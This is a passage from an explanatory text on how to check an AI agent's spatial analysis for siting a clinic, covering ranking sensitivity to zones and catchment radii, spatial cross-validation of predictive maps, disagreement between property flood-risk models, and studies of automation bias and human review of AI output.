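Testing only one alternative set of zones gives weak evidence, according to Lee and colleagues, because two sets can agree even if many others would give different results. A better test for the clinic would use several sets, such as census tracts, postcodes, and square grids with different starting points. Wong recommends reporting the full range of results, which is easy when a GIS already holds the data for each set of zones.

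The catchment radius needs the same treatment. The eight blocks from the start of this section show how much can depend on it. Each row of the table gives the demand that a clinic in each block would serve at one radius, measured in blocks on either side of the clinic.

| Catchment | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Block 7 | Block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
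| Own block only | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| One block each side | 12 | 14 | 14 | 22 | 22 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Two blocks each side | 14 | 24 | 34 | 26 | 26 | 34 | 24 | 14 |

Block 3 ranks among the worst sites when the catchment is smallest and among the best when it is largest. Blocks 4 and 5 never rank below joint third, so they belong on any shortlist. Whether they should rank above blocks 3 and 6 depends on how far patients will travel.

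For phone data, a city can reweight the sample by dividing each site's count by its estimated coverage, although this cannot recover a group that the data omit entirely. Without an estimate, it can calculate how large the bias would have to be to reverse the order. Suppose site A has 50 phones and site B has 36. B is actually busier if its coverage is less than 36/50, or 72%, of A's. The table of supplies implies that, in the North Carolina audit, coverage at the places with older and more non-white voters was only about 47% of that at the places with younger and whiter voters. So if B's visitors are much older than A's, the order could easily be wrong. The difference of 14 phones could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 9.

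If the agent used a language model's rating, the simplest test is to remove the rating and rank the parcels again. If the top parcel changes, someone should ask what the rating measured and whether the city has real data on it.

Three sets of zones, three radii and two sets of weights give 18 rankings of the 40 parcels. A useful summary is how often each parcel reaches the top five. A parcel that does so in 17 rankings is a safer choice than one that comes first in two and ranks below tenth in the rest. The city should decide which variants to run before anyone sees the results, since someone who favours a parcel could otherwise search for the zones that put it first. All 18 rankings use the same parcels and records, so a parcel that the agent dropped by mistake will be missing from every one.

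A site that does well in only some of the rankings may still be good. Mennis points out that a result which appears at one scale may be real, and may show the scale at which something happens. Lee's team go further and argue that a good reason for choosing a particular unit is stronger evidence than agreement across many units. If records from the existing clinics show that most patients walk less than 500 m, the ranking for that distance deserves more weight than the one for 2 km. If nobody knows how far patients travel, the city would learn more by asking them than by producing another set of rankings.

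## Predictive maps with overstated accuracy

A city that wants to know who goes without care can usually afford to survey only some of its streets. Suppose it asks households on 300 of its 3,000 streets about care they needed but did not get in the past year. A predictive model can estimate the answer for the other 2,700 streets, and the clinic agent can then rank the parcels by the result.

The model uses predictors, which are facts the city has for every street, such as residents' ages, their incomes and the distance to the nearest clinic. An algorithm finds patterns linking these predictors to the survey answers on the surveyed streets. A random forest, one of the most common algorithms for such maps, builds several hundred decision trees from random parts of the data and averages their estimates. The software then applies the patterns to the 2,700 streets without a survey. The finished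 map has a colour for all 3,000 streets, and a reader can't tell which 300 were surveyed.

### Random hold-out tests

Developers usually test such a model by withholding some of the data at random. The city could train the model on 270 surveyed streets, predict values for the other 30 and compare the predictions with the survey. Cross-validation, a more thorough version, splits the data into several parts, called folds, and withholds each in turn, so that every surveyed street is used for testing once.

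This test overstates the map's accuracy if the interviewers worked in only six neighbourhoods, on 50 streets in each. Nearby places tend to resemble each other (spatial autocorrelation), so a test street is easy to predict when there are training streets around the corner. Most of the other 2,700 streets have no training streets nearby.

Suppose the correlation between two streets falls with the distance *d* between them as e^(−*d*/*a*), where *a* is 1 km. The best estimate for a street from one neighbour then accounts for a share e^(−2*d*/*a*) of the variation between streets. This share, called R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the overall average.

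| Distance to the surveyed neighbour | R² |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.82 |
| 500 m | 0.37 |
| 1 km | 0.14 |
| 2 km | 0.02 |

This method uses only the answer from a nearby street, with no data on age, income or health. It would still do very well in a random test inside the six neighbourhoods.

*How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) tested the effect on simulated images, using a decision tree that could memorise local patterns of noise. As the range of the spatial correlation grew, the error measured by the random test fell while the true error rose. According to the paper, the number of independent samples in an image grows as *n*²/*r*², where *n* is the image's width and height in pixels and *r* is the range, in pixels, over which pixels resemble each other. Leaving constants aside, an image of a million pixels with a range of 50 pixels contains only about 400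 independent samples.

### Spatial cross-validation

Spatial cross-validation withholds whole areas instead of scattered points:

1. Divide the map into blocks wider than the distance over which places resemble each other.
2. Withhold one block, with all the surveyed streets in it.
3. Train the model on the remaining streets, sometimes leaving out those just outside the withheld block as well.
4. Predict the withheld streets and record the errors.
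5. Repeat until every block has been withheld once, then combine the errors.

In 2020, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues demonstrated the difference to ecologists in an influential paper, *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Two widely used maps of tropical forest biomass had good test scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, and the researchers argued that the tests were at fault. They used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries to get biomass figures for about 60,000 squares of 1 km. They trained a random forest on 36 satellite, climate and terrain predictors, then tested it first with ten random folds and then with 44 geographic clusters.

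| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters withheld | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Average biomass used everywhere, no predictors | – | 82 |

The model did barely better than predicting the average when whole clusters were withheld. Ploton and colleagues also predicted 1,000 squares one at a time, removing all training data within a set distance of each. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was about 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. A second model that used only geographic coordinates did about as well as the first, so the satellite and climate data contributed very little.

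### Recent results for land use and the census

Newer models also produce maps with overstated accuracy. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) trained five neural networks to map land use on 408 satellite tiles. For each of six land-use classes, they divided the area that both the network's map and the hand-drawn map assigned to the class by the area that either map assigned to it. They then averaged the six results to score the network. The scores were 0.05 to 0.09 lower when the tiles withheld for testing were runs of neighbouring tiles instead of random ones.

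Scores for unused land, a class that includes vacant plots between buildings, fell by an average of 0.13 in the stricter test, where no network scored above 0.25 for that class. A city looking for empty parcels for clinics would depend on it. The true drop may be larger, because Parajuli and colleagues had lost the tiles' coordinates and had to use export order as a stand-in for location.

The results also varied from place to place, which random folds did not show. One network scored about 0.55 on each of three random folds, but 0.33, 0.57 and 0.51 on three different parts of the valley. Some of that variation is due to the land, since the first part has almost no river to find.

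The test can also change which model looks worth using. The US Census Bureau's Low Response Score predicts where many households will fail to return their census forms, and the Bureau uses it to plan outreach. Ben-David (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, compared the simple regression behind the score with models that also use information from neighbouring census tracts. With random folds on 2010 data, the best of the neighbour-based models had a typical error of 3.9 percentage points, against 5.0 for the regression. With whole regions withheld, the same model had an error of 5.1 points, against 5.2 for the regression.

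So nearly all the advantage came from using response rates in neighbouring areas, which the Bureau doesn't have before a census. The model that best fitted the existing data performed worst of the three neighbour-based models on withheld regions, though by less than 0.1 points. Ben-David, who works at the Bureau, recommends reporting both tests.

### The case for a probability sample

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues replied that the stricter test is too pessimistic. A map's accuracy is an average over every place on it, including places close to training data, where prediction is easier. A test that uses only distant places leaves these out. It can also withhold a whole type of environment from training, so that a model trained on lowland forest has to make predictions for mountains.

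They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, which let them calculate any model's real error. They drew 500 training samples in each of three layouts and compared the real error with each test's estimate. When the training locations were spread randomly or evenly, the random folds estimated the error almost exactly and the spatial tests overstated it. When the locations were clustered, the random folds understated the error and the spatial tests still overstated it.

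Wadoux and colleagues therefore recommend a probability sample, in which every place in the mapped area has a known, nonzero chance of being tested. This gives an estimate of the map's accuracy that is right on average, however strong the spatial autocorrelation is. Some test places will be next to training places, but only about as often as places on the map generally are. If a city visits 400 randomly drawn parcels and finds that its land-use map is right about 340 of them, the map's estimated accuracy is 85%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. Auditors can sample finished decisions in the same way.

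The two groups' findings are compatible. The African inventories were clustered, with large areas of unsampled forest between them, and both groups would expect random folds to overstate the accuracy of a map made from such data. They still disagree about what to do when nobody can pay for new visits.

In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) suggest measuring how far each place on the map is from its nearest training place, then choosing the folds so that test places are about as far from the training data. They repeated the Amazon experiment with four layouts, and this matching method gave reliable estimates in three. In the fourth, the model had to predict a separate region, and even the matching method and spatial cross-validation gave estimates that were too optimistic. Linnenbrink also led the work on the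 matching method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

| Surveyed places | Where the city needs predictions | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread randomly or evenly | The same city | Random folds |
| Clustered in a few neighbourhoods | The whole city | Folds matched by distance |
| All in one city | A different city | Whole districts withheld, though the real error may be larger |

A probability sample of the area that needs predictions is better than any of these.

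### The area of applicability

Even a fair accuracy figure is an average, so the error at the clinic's site may be larger. If a new estate differs from every surveyed street, the model has no basis for its estimate there. Random forests can give an uncertainty range with each estimate, but *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) shows an example in which that range stays just as narrow far outside the training data.

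They propose calculating an area of applicability, the part of the map where the error from cross-validation should hold on average. The calculation treats the predictors as coordinates and measures how far a new place is from the training data:

1. Put all the predictors on one scale by subtracting each one's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model.
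3. Measure the distance from the new place to the most similar training place.
4. Divide by the average distance between training places to get the dissimilarity index.
5. Withhold the prediction if the index is above a threshold.

Suppose the model has two predictors. On the surveyed streets, the share of residents over 75 averages 8% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and density averages 50 homes per hectare with a standard deviation of 20. Age has an importance of 2 and density 1. A street with 20% over 75 and 90 homes per hectare has the coordinates (20 − 8)/4 × 2 = 6 and (90 − 50)/20 × 1 = 2. The most similar surveyed street, with 14% over 75 and 70 homes per hectare, has the coordinates 3 and 1, so the distance between them is √((6 − 3)² + (2 − 1)²) ≈ 3.2. If surveyed streets are 2.8 apart on average, the index is 3.2/2.8 ≈ 1.1.

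To set the threshold, the software calculates the same index for every surveyed street, comparing it with the most similar street in a different fold. Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold so that 95% of the training places fell below it. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the average error in areas below the threshold was almost equal to the cross-validation error, and the error elsewhere was considerably higher. If the city's threshold were 0.5, the street in the example would get no prediction.

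In a simulation for *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 100 random places in Europe. Cross-validation estimated an error of 0.05, but the actual error over the whole map was 0.10. Excluding places outside the area of applicability lowered the actual error to 0.044.

One odd training place is enough to make a new place count as familiar on this index. Schumacher and colleagues therefore also count how many training places are within the threshold of the new place. In their simulation, predictions tended to be better where this count was higher. Neither measure accounts for factors missing from the predictors. If a charity runs a free clinic in one district and no map layer records it, the streets there can count as familiar even though the model overestimates their need.

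Withholding predictions leaves gaps in the map, and the clinic agent must not treat a gap as zero need. The city can use the gaps to decide where to survey next.

### Flood and wildfire scores for single homes

Several companies sell climate-risk scores for individual properties. First Street's flood score, for example, combines the likelihood of flooding with its potential depth, according to the company's *Flood Model Methodology*. Flood models simulate how water moves, which is much more than filling in a map from sampled places, but their accuracy at one address is just as hard to judge. Most homes have never flooded, so researchers often compare models with each other.

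*Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026) compares First Street's estimates of average yearly damage for about 83 million US houses with those of CoreLogic, whose data many banks and insurers use. The table gives the correlation between the two companies' estimates.

| Hazard | Single houses | Census tract averages | County averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane wind | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
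| Wildfire | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flood | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

CoreLogic and First Street had nearly the same average estimate of yearly flood damage to a house, at 0.055% and 0.058% of the cost of rebuilding it. But their estimates for the same house differed by an average of 0.090% of that cost, which is more than either company's average estimate. For all three hazards together, the average difference was $322 a year, and for one house in a hundred it was about $5,600 or more.

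Totals can agree even when the individual results do not, as with addresses misplaced near a flood line. In *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Schubert, Mach and Sanders compared First Street's data for Los Angeles County with their own more detailed model. For a flood with a 1% chance per year, First Street's data put 495,000 people at risk and their model put 425,000. Yet only 24% of the land that flooded in at least one model flooded in both. By the same measure, two models that each flag 1,000 homes, 400 of them in common, would score 25% (400 out of 1,600). The 24% excludes land that stayed dry in both models, so it does not mean that they disagree about three quarters of the county.

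Other comparisons also found disagreement about single properties. CarbonPlan compared flood and wildfire results from the suppliers XDI and Jupiter Intelligence and found that they were similar for whole states but differed systematically for single properties (summarised in Dusseau, 2026). It cautions that part of the difference may arise because XDI scores the value at risk while Jupiter scores the hazard. A UK industry group had 13 companies rate the same 100 properties, and some companies rated a property highly vulnerable to flooding where others found no risk. The group deliberately gave incomplete addresses for 20 of the properties, and one model placed a well-known Boston store on a road with a similar name in Atlanta (Carrier Management, 2025).

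When two models disagree about a house, at least one is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which.

### Why a district estimate can be better than a house estimate

A model's error for a house has two parts. One is shared by the whole district, for instance because the model has too much rain falling there. The other belongs to the house alone. If the parts are independent, with standard deviations *s* and *h*, and the house errors are independent of each other, then:

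typical error of an average over *n* houses = √(*s*² + *h*²/*n*)

Suppose *s* is 10 cm of flood depth and *h* is 50 cm. The typical error is 51 cm for one house but only about 10 cm for the average of 400 houses. The district average could be good enough for planning a drainage scheme, but nobody could tell from the estimate for one house whether water would get over a 30 cm doorstep.

Some of the error for individual houses comes from details that a national model leaves out. The First Street model in the Los Angeles comparison calculated floods on a 30 m grid, then used finer ground heights to draw the result on a 3 m grid, which makes the map look detailed enough for a single house. When Schubert and colleagues added 153,280 street drains to their own model, its estimate of the number of people at risk fell by 32%.

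Damage also depends on the building. In an interview quoted in FlowingData's *Zillow removed climate risk scores because property level modeling is not foolproof* (2025), Howard Botts, chief scientist of the risk-data company Cotality, lists the foundation, the first-floor height and whether there is a basement as factors. Two neighbouring houses at the same elevation can therefore suffer very different damage from the same flood.

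However, averaging does not remove the shared error, and neighbouring houses often have similar errors, which cancel less than the formula implies. In the study by Amornsiripanitch and colleagues, the flood correlation for census tracts was still only 0.34. For individual municipalities in Los Angeles, First Street's estimates of the people and property at risk typically differed from those of the two local models by a factor of 4 to 18. District estimates also need to be tested at the district scale.

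### Zillow's removal of climate-risk scores

Zillow, the largest US property listings site, announced in autumn 2024 that it would show First Street's scores for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality. In November 2025 it removed them from more than one million listings. Estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and some homeowners found no way to challenge their scores, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*. Zillow replaced the scores with a link to First Street's website, where buyers can still see them for free. Its competitors Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com kept showing the data, USC Dornsife reports.

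Zillow removed climate data from its listings after a complaint from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies listings to sites like Zillow. The service objected that most of the flood predictions had not been updated in almost five years, although they had clearly "ended up being very wrong" (Inman's *Zillow reverses course and removes climate data from listings* (2025)).

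Five years without a flood are weak evidence against one house's flood-risk score. If the yearly chance is 1%, the house has a 95% chance of staying dry for five years (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), so even a perfect score would look wrong to most owners. A fair test would count floods among many houses with the same score, across many storms in different places, because one storm can flood a whole neighbourhood.

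First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, replied that the company's data had proved highly accurate in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. He was judging his own company's data, and his claim concerns fire, whereas the listing service objected to the flood maps. The comparisons between models are better evidence that a flood score for a single house deserves little confidence. But buyers who ignore the scores may have only the federal flood maps, which are often outdated. Bloomberg's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025) calls ratings like First Street's a big improvement on those maps.

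A listing could instead show scores from two or three suppliers, so that buyers see when the scores conflict. An owner could then have a surveyor measure the height of the ground and the first floor, and the supplier could use the measurements to recalculate the score. The city could do the same for any clinic parcel that one flood model puts inside the flood zone and another leaves out.

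## Spatial errors that reviewers miss

A reviewer checking the clinic ranking will probably look at the map first. Some errors are obvious there, but others leave the map looking correct. The table lists the errors from easiest to hardest to see. The order is a judgement based on what each error changes on the map, because no published experiment seems to have compared them all.

| Error | What the reviewer sees | Evidence that would reveal it |
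|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude swapped for a whole layer | Bus stops in the Indian Ocean | The map itself |
| Buffer in the wrong units | All 40 parcels pass, or hardly any | The number of parcels before and after the step |
| One clinic placed on the wrong street | A clinic symbol in a plausible spot | The address, or someone who knows the area |
| Every point shifted by tens of metres | Points in roughly the right places | A surveyed point or a detailed aerial image |
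| Wrong value on a correct shape | A parcel in an ordinary colour | The original record, or a visit |
| Missing records | Empty space, or a slightly shorter list | A count from the source, or an independent list |
| Accurate map of a past state | A detailed, consistent map | A newer observation with a date |
| Ranking that depends on arbitrary zones | A clear order from first to last | The same ranking with other zones |
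| Analysis of a different question | A complete answer | The request, compared with the code |

The order also depends on the reviewer. A nurse who works in the district might notice a misplaced clinic at once, while a GIS analyst in another city has no reason to doubt its location.

People often test a map on a place they know. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes trials of an audio and touch map for blind and low-vision readers. One participant found that a familiar area matched their memory, then asked, "can I count on this for a place I don't know?" Often they can't, because errors can be much more common in some areas than in others, as with the rural addresses in Puerto Rico.

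### The limits of looking

On a 1:50,000 map, a 20 m shift moves a symbol by 0.4 mm, and a dot 2 mm wide would still cover the true position. On a 1:2,500 plan the same shift is 8 mm, which is easy to see, but only if the plan also shows something in its correct position to compare it with. If the bus stops and the parcels have both moved 20 m in the same direction, they still line up with each other at any scale.

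The usual scores for locating photographs can also hide small shifts. *GeoContext* (2026) points out that a model that names the building next door may be only 80 m off and so score the same as one that gives a perfect answer.

A missing record leaves no mark on a map. An empty part of the clinic map could mean that the area has no clinic, that nobody collected data there, or that the agent lost a clinic in a join. To tell these apart, the reviewer needs to know how many clinics there should be.

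People also miss things that are in plain view. In *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, participants overlooked many targets in aerial photographs, especially small ones and those far from the centre. Finding one problem can also make people less likely to find the next, an effect radiologists call "satisfaction of search". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites studies in which expert searchers missed further abnormalities after finding the first. A reviewer who corrects one clinic wrongly placed in the sea might likewise feel that the checking is done.

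Wrong values are hard to spot when they match their surroundings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) tested models that grade damage to buildings after a disaster. Damaged buildings usually stand near other damaged buildings, and the models relied on this. In artificial test cases with a damaged building among intact ones, they detected only 1% to 6% of the damage. Adding a component that judged each building on its own raised this to between 13% and 39%. On the finished map, a missed building has the same colour as the rest of its street, as a reader would expect.

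### Working tools with the wrong analysis inside

Some agents deliver an interactive tool instead of a fixed map, so the user can move a slider and watch the answer change. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three language models each build such tools for 150 business questions. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of the tools did not work, which any user would notice. Of the working tools, 35.5% to 81.9% got at least one part of the question wrong, such as the goal, a limit or the subset of data.

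One task was to find how much two kinds of advertising would have to increase for a division's sales to pass $950,000, counting only weeks with little advertising of a third kind. GPT-5 built a tool with sliders and a heat map, which showed that sales could reach only $933,027. The researchers' own system found increases that raised predicted sales to $1,253,612. GPT-5's code had two mistakes that weren't visible on the screen. It trained its prediction model on all weeks, and it searched a range of increases that barely changed the prediction.

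Gathani and colleagues were arguing for their own system, and stronger models have since appeared. An AI judge did the scoring, although it agreed with a person on 90% of a sample of 40. Still, a clinic tool could have the same fault. When the official changes the bus-stop limit from 400 m to 300 m, the tool might redraw the circles on the map without recalculating the ranking. Someone who saw the circles shrink would have good reason to think the slider worked.

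### How map design affects trust

Most maps don't show how reliable their data are. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested how showing this uncertainty affects trust. In the study, 161 people in the United States saw six maps on topics such as health and housing, where the size of a circle on each state showed its value. Of these people, 82 saw circles with sharp edges, and the other 79 saw fuzzy edges that were fuzzier where the estimate was less certain. Everyone rated each map on 12 words, including "accurate" and "honest".

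The odds of a higher trust rating were 63% lower for the fuzzy maps than for the sharp ones. Trust fell further as the uncertainty increased, but maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from the sharp ones. Ratings fell most for words such as "correct" and "error-free" and hardly changed for "fair" and "honest", so readers seem to have doubted the figures more than the mapmaker.

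Both groups saw the same values, and every legend stated that the data came from samples. People therefore trusted the sharp maps more only because those maps left out the uncertainty. But the researchers assigned the uncertainty levels at random, so the experiment cannot show whether people would trust good data more than bad data.

Lower trust is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and there is less evidence on whether it does. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took better precautions when a weather map gave a range instead of a single forecast, with no loss of trust. In another, showing uncertainty on hazard maps changed where people chose to live, but risk-takers interpreted the uncertainty differently from cautious people.

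There seems to be no published experiment on whether precise-looking symbols make people surer of a position, for example a sharp pin rather than a shaded circle. The Kansas farm case suggests that they might, since police treated a default point for the whole country as a real address.

People who use maps at work may not ask how accurate the maps are. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports on training 91 disaster practitioners to use damage maps that software makes from drone images. Only one of their questions was about how the model was evaluated. They mostly asked whether the maps would fit into their existing work. The training had already covered the system's typical errors, which may partly explain why they asked so little about accuracy.

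### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice from software, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. Most experiments test only wrong advice.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes*, had 53 students drive simulated routes three times to learn them. The students then drove each route again with a simulated GPS that gave the wrong direction at half of the junctions. Students who saw the correct turn after each choice were right about 70% of the time, whether the GPS was right or wrong. Students who got no feedback were right 87% of the time when the GPS was right and 52% when it was wrong. Random guesses would have been right about 43% of the time. An official who approves a clinic site is more like the students without feedback, because it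 may take years to learn that the site was a poor choice.

Training may help reviewers reject wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, sometimes from an AI system, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, where they could check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Many of these trials had correct advice, and when the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

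The cadets had also done better in practice and took the test three years later, so their training is only one possible explanation. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests that it includes cases where people kept an answer the AI had just confirmed.

How often people catch an error depends heavily on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors.

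| Planted error | Share caught | A similar error in the clinic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% | A wrong house number |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% | Bus stops from an old file |
| Number that broke the written definitions | 31% | Straight-line distance where the rule says walking distance |

The clinic errors are only analogies. Reviewers can easily catch an old file only if its date is on the screen, as the years were in the company tables. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus to the most accurate people made no clear difference. When people had to type in the correct number to reject a suggestion, they rejected fewer of both the right and the wrong suggestions.

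AI advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was an AI system's assessment. The first ten assessments were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. These effects are far larger than those in the aircraft experiment, possibly because the people judging aircraft had to give their own answer before they saw any advice.

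Advice can also pull people part of the way towards a wrong answer. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer guesses that 300 people live near a parcel, the agent reports 500 and the reviewer settles on 400, the reviewer has given the agent's figure a weight of 0.5. That is reasonable if the agent's figure is independent and about as reliable as the reviewer's, but harmful if the agent has counted people across a river with no bridge.

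Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found an influence of about this size. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct judgement. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

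People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those. Richer displays changed how often people accepted correct advice but did not detectably help them catch wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help ignored useful advice 3.9% of the time and let wrong advice change a correct answer 1.7% of the time. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

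These results vary too much for a single rate of automation bias to apply to map review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### Time, volume and rare errors

In the pathology experiment, the experts judged half of the images under a time limit. Rosbach and colleagues found that the time limit did not make experts abandon correct judgements for wrong AI estimates more often. When experts did so under time pressure, though, their errors were larger, because they relied more on the AI.

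Software can also produce far more cases than people can study closely. *Where are the Whales* (2025) describes a system that searches satellite images of the sea and shows experts only small squares around anything unusual. In one image covering 1,056 km², it flagged 220 points, and three experts labelled them all in a total of 31 minutes, or about eight seconds per point at most. An expert may be able to recognise a whale in that time, but could not find out whether a parcel record is out of date.

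The experts in such a system never see the whales that the software failed to flag. Similarly, a reviewer who receives only the top ten clinic parcels never sees good parcels that the software ranked lower. Even when the whole image is available, computer aids can lead people to stop searching too soon and miss targets that the aid did not mark, as *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) notes.

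Rare errors are harder to catch because people get used to answering "no". Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of these cells, even though they knew the 10% figure. Miss rates were lower when cancerous cells were more common.

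Asking more people did not help. A majority vote of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than the average student did. If each of three reviewers independently has a probability *p* of catching an error, a majority catches it with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers work independently and each catches an error with probability *p*, a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer whenever *p* is below 0.5. With *p* = 0.4, for example, the majority catches only 35% of errors. If a single objection were enough to stop a case, the three reviewers would catch 78% of errors, but they would also stop more cases that were fine.

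Better software can make the remaining errors harder to find. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi, 2026), 801 people checked pairs of faces that recognition software had wrongly matched. They caught some of the false matches, but did worse when the software used a stricter threshold, probably because only the most similar faces pass it. The same could happen as GIS agents improve. If software removes every clinic wrongly placed in the sea, reviewers will see fewer errors, but the remaining ones will look normal on a map.

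### When reviewers add accuracy

Earlier research suggested that people and AI systems do not automatically work well together. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for the view that results depend on trusting the AI to the right degree and giving it suitable tasks. Several studies since that meta-analysis have found that reviewers improved the results, and they offer some clues about why.

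One factor is expertise in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies without automation bias, and all four had experts doing work that matched their jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the result. But the radiologists were experts reading mammograms and still showed the bias, so expertise alone is not enough. Local knowledge may also matter. *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping* (2025) has people check a school map that software made from satellite images, partly because local reviewers probably know better what schools in their region look like.

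Independent judgement also seems to help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI model's two most likely answers did much better when the model was right, but did not improve meaningfully when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. A reviewer checking a clinic parcel could measure the distance to the nearest bus stop before looking at the agent's figure.

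Review can be worthwhile even if people accept some wrong advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court cases in which one side had not responded. Reviewers with AI help caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost by following the rest. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every legal requirement, so much of the gain came from people accepting its advice.

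The best evidence from maps comes from Wisconsin, where large cattle farms generally may not spread manure on fields in February and March. For *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) gave the state's environmental agency 533 satellite detections of possible spreading. Staff at the central office looked at each one and passed 123 to regional specialists, who confirmed manure in 64 cases. About 12% of all detections were confirmed, compared with 52% of those that passed the screening.

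The staff added information that the software lacked. Summer images helped them recognise shrubs, buildings and roads that the software had mistaken for manure on snow. Low-confidence detections were much less likely to be real than high-confidence ones before the screening, but about equally reliable after it. The staff could also reject a detection, and the specialists could visit a field or call the farmer. Reviewers of the school in Minab, by contrast, renewed an old label without looking at the place again. Because the Wisconsin staff had expertise, independent images and authority, the trial cannot show which of the three mattered most.

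Rothbacher and colleagues assumed that the 410 detections the staff rejected were all false, but their own data cast doubt on this. An environmental group was checking detections at the same time, and 57 went to both organisations. The group visited 24 that the agency had not followed up and confirmed manure at eight. The sample is small, and the group's volunteers could only look from public roads, but these results suggest that the screening also removed a fair number of real cases.

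## Automatic checks before human review

A reviewer looking at a map cannot see that parcel 31 is missing, but a program can compare the parcel numbers in two files in a fraction of a second. It works as well on the hundredth analysis of the day as on the first. Software can find many of the errors that people overlook, as long as somebody can state in advance what a correct analysis must look like:

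- distances or areas in degrees, or in an unsuitable coordinate reference system (CRS)
- records that disappear or appear twice
- impossible values, such as a negative distance or a flood zone that covers 130% of a parcel
- invalid shapes, such as an outline that crosses itself
- forbidden shortcuts, such as straight-line distance in a study of walking routes
- missing steps, such as a script that should match places by position but never runs a spatial join

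An agent can often fix these faults before anyone opens the map.

### How GeoContra checks a script

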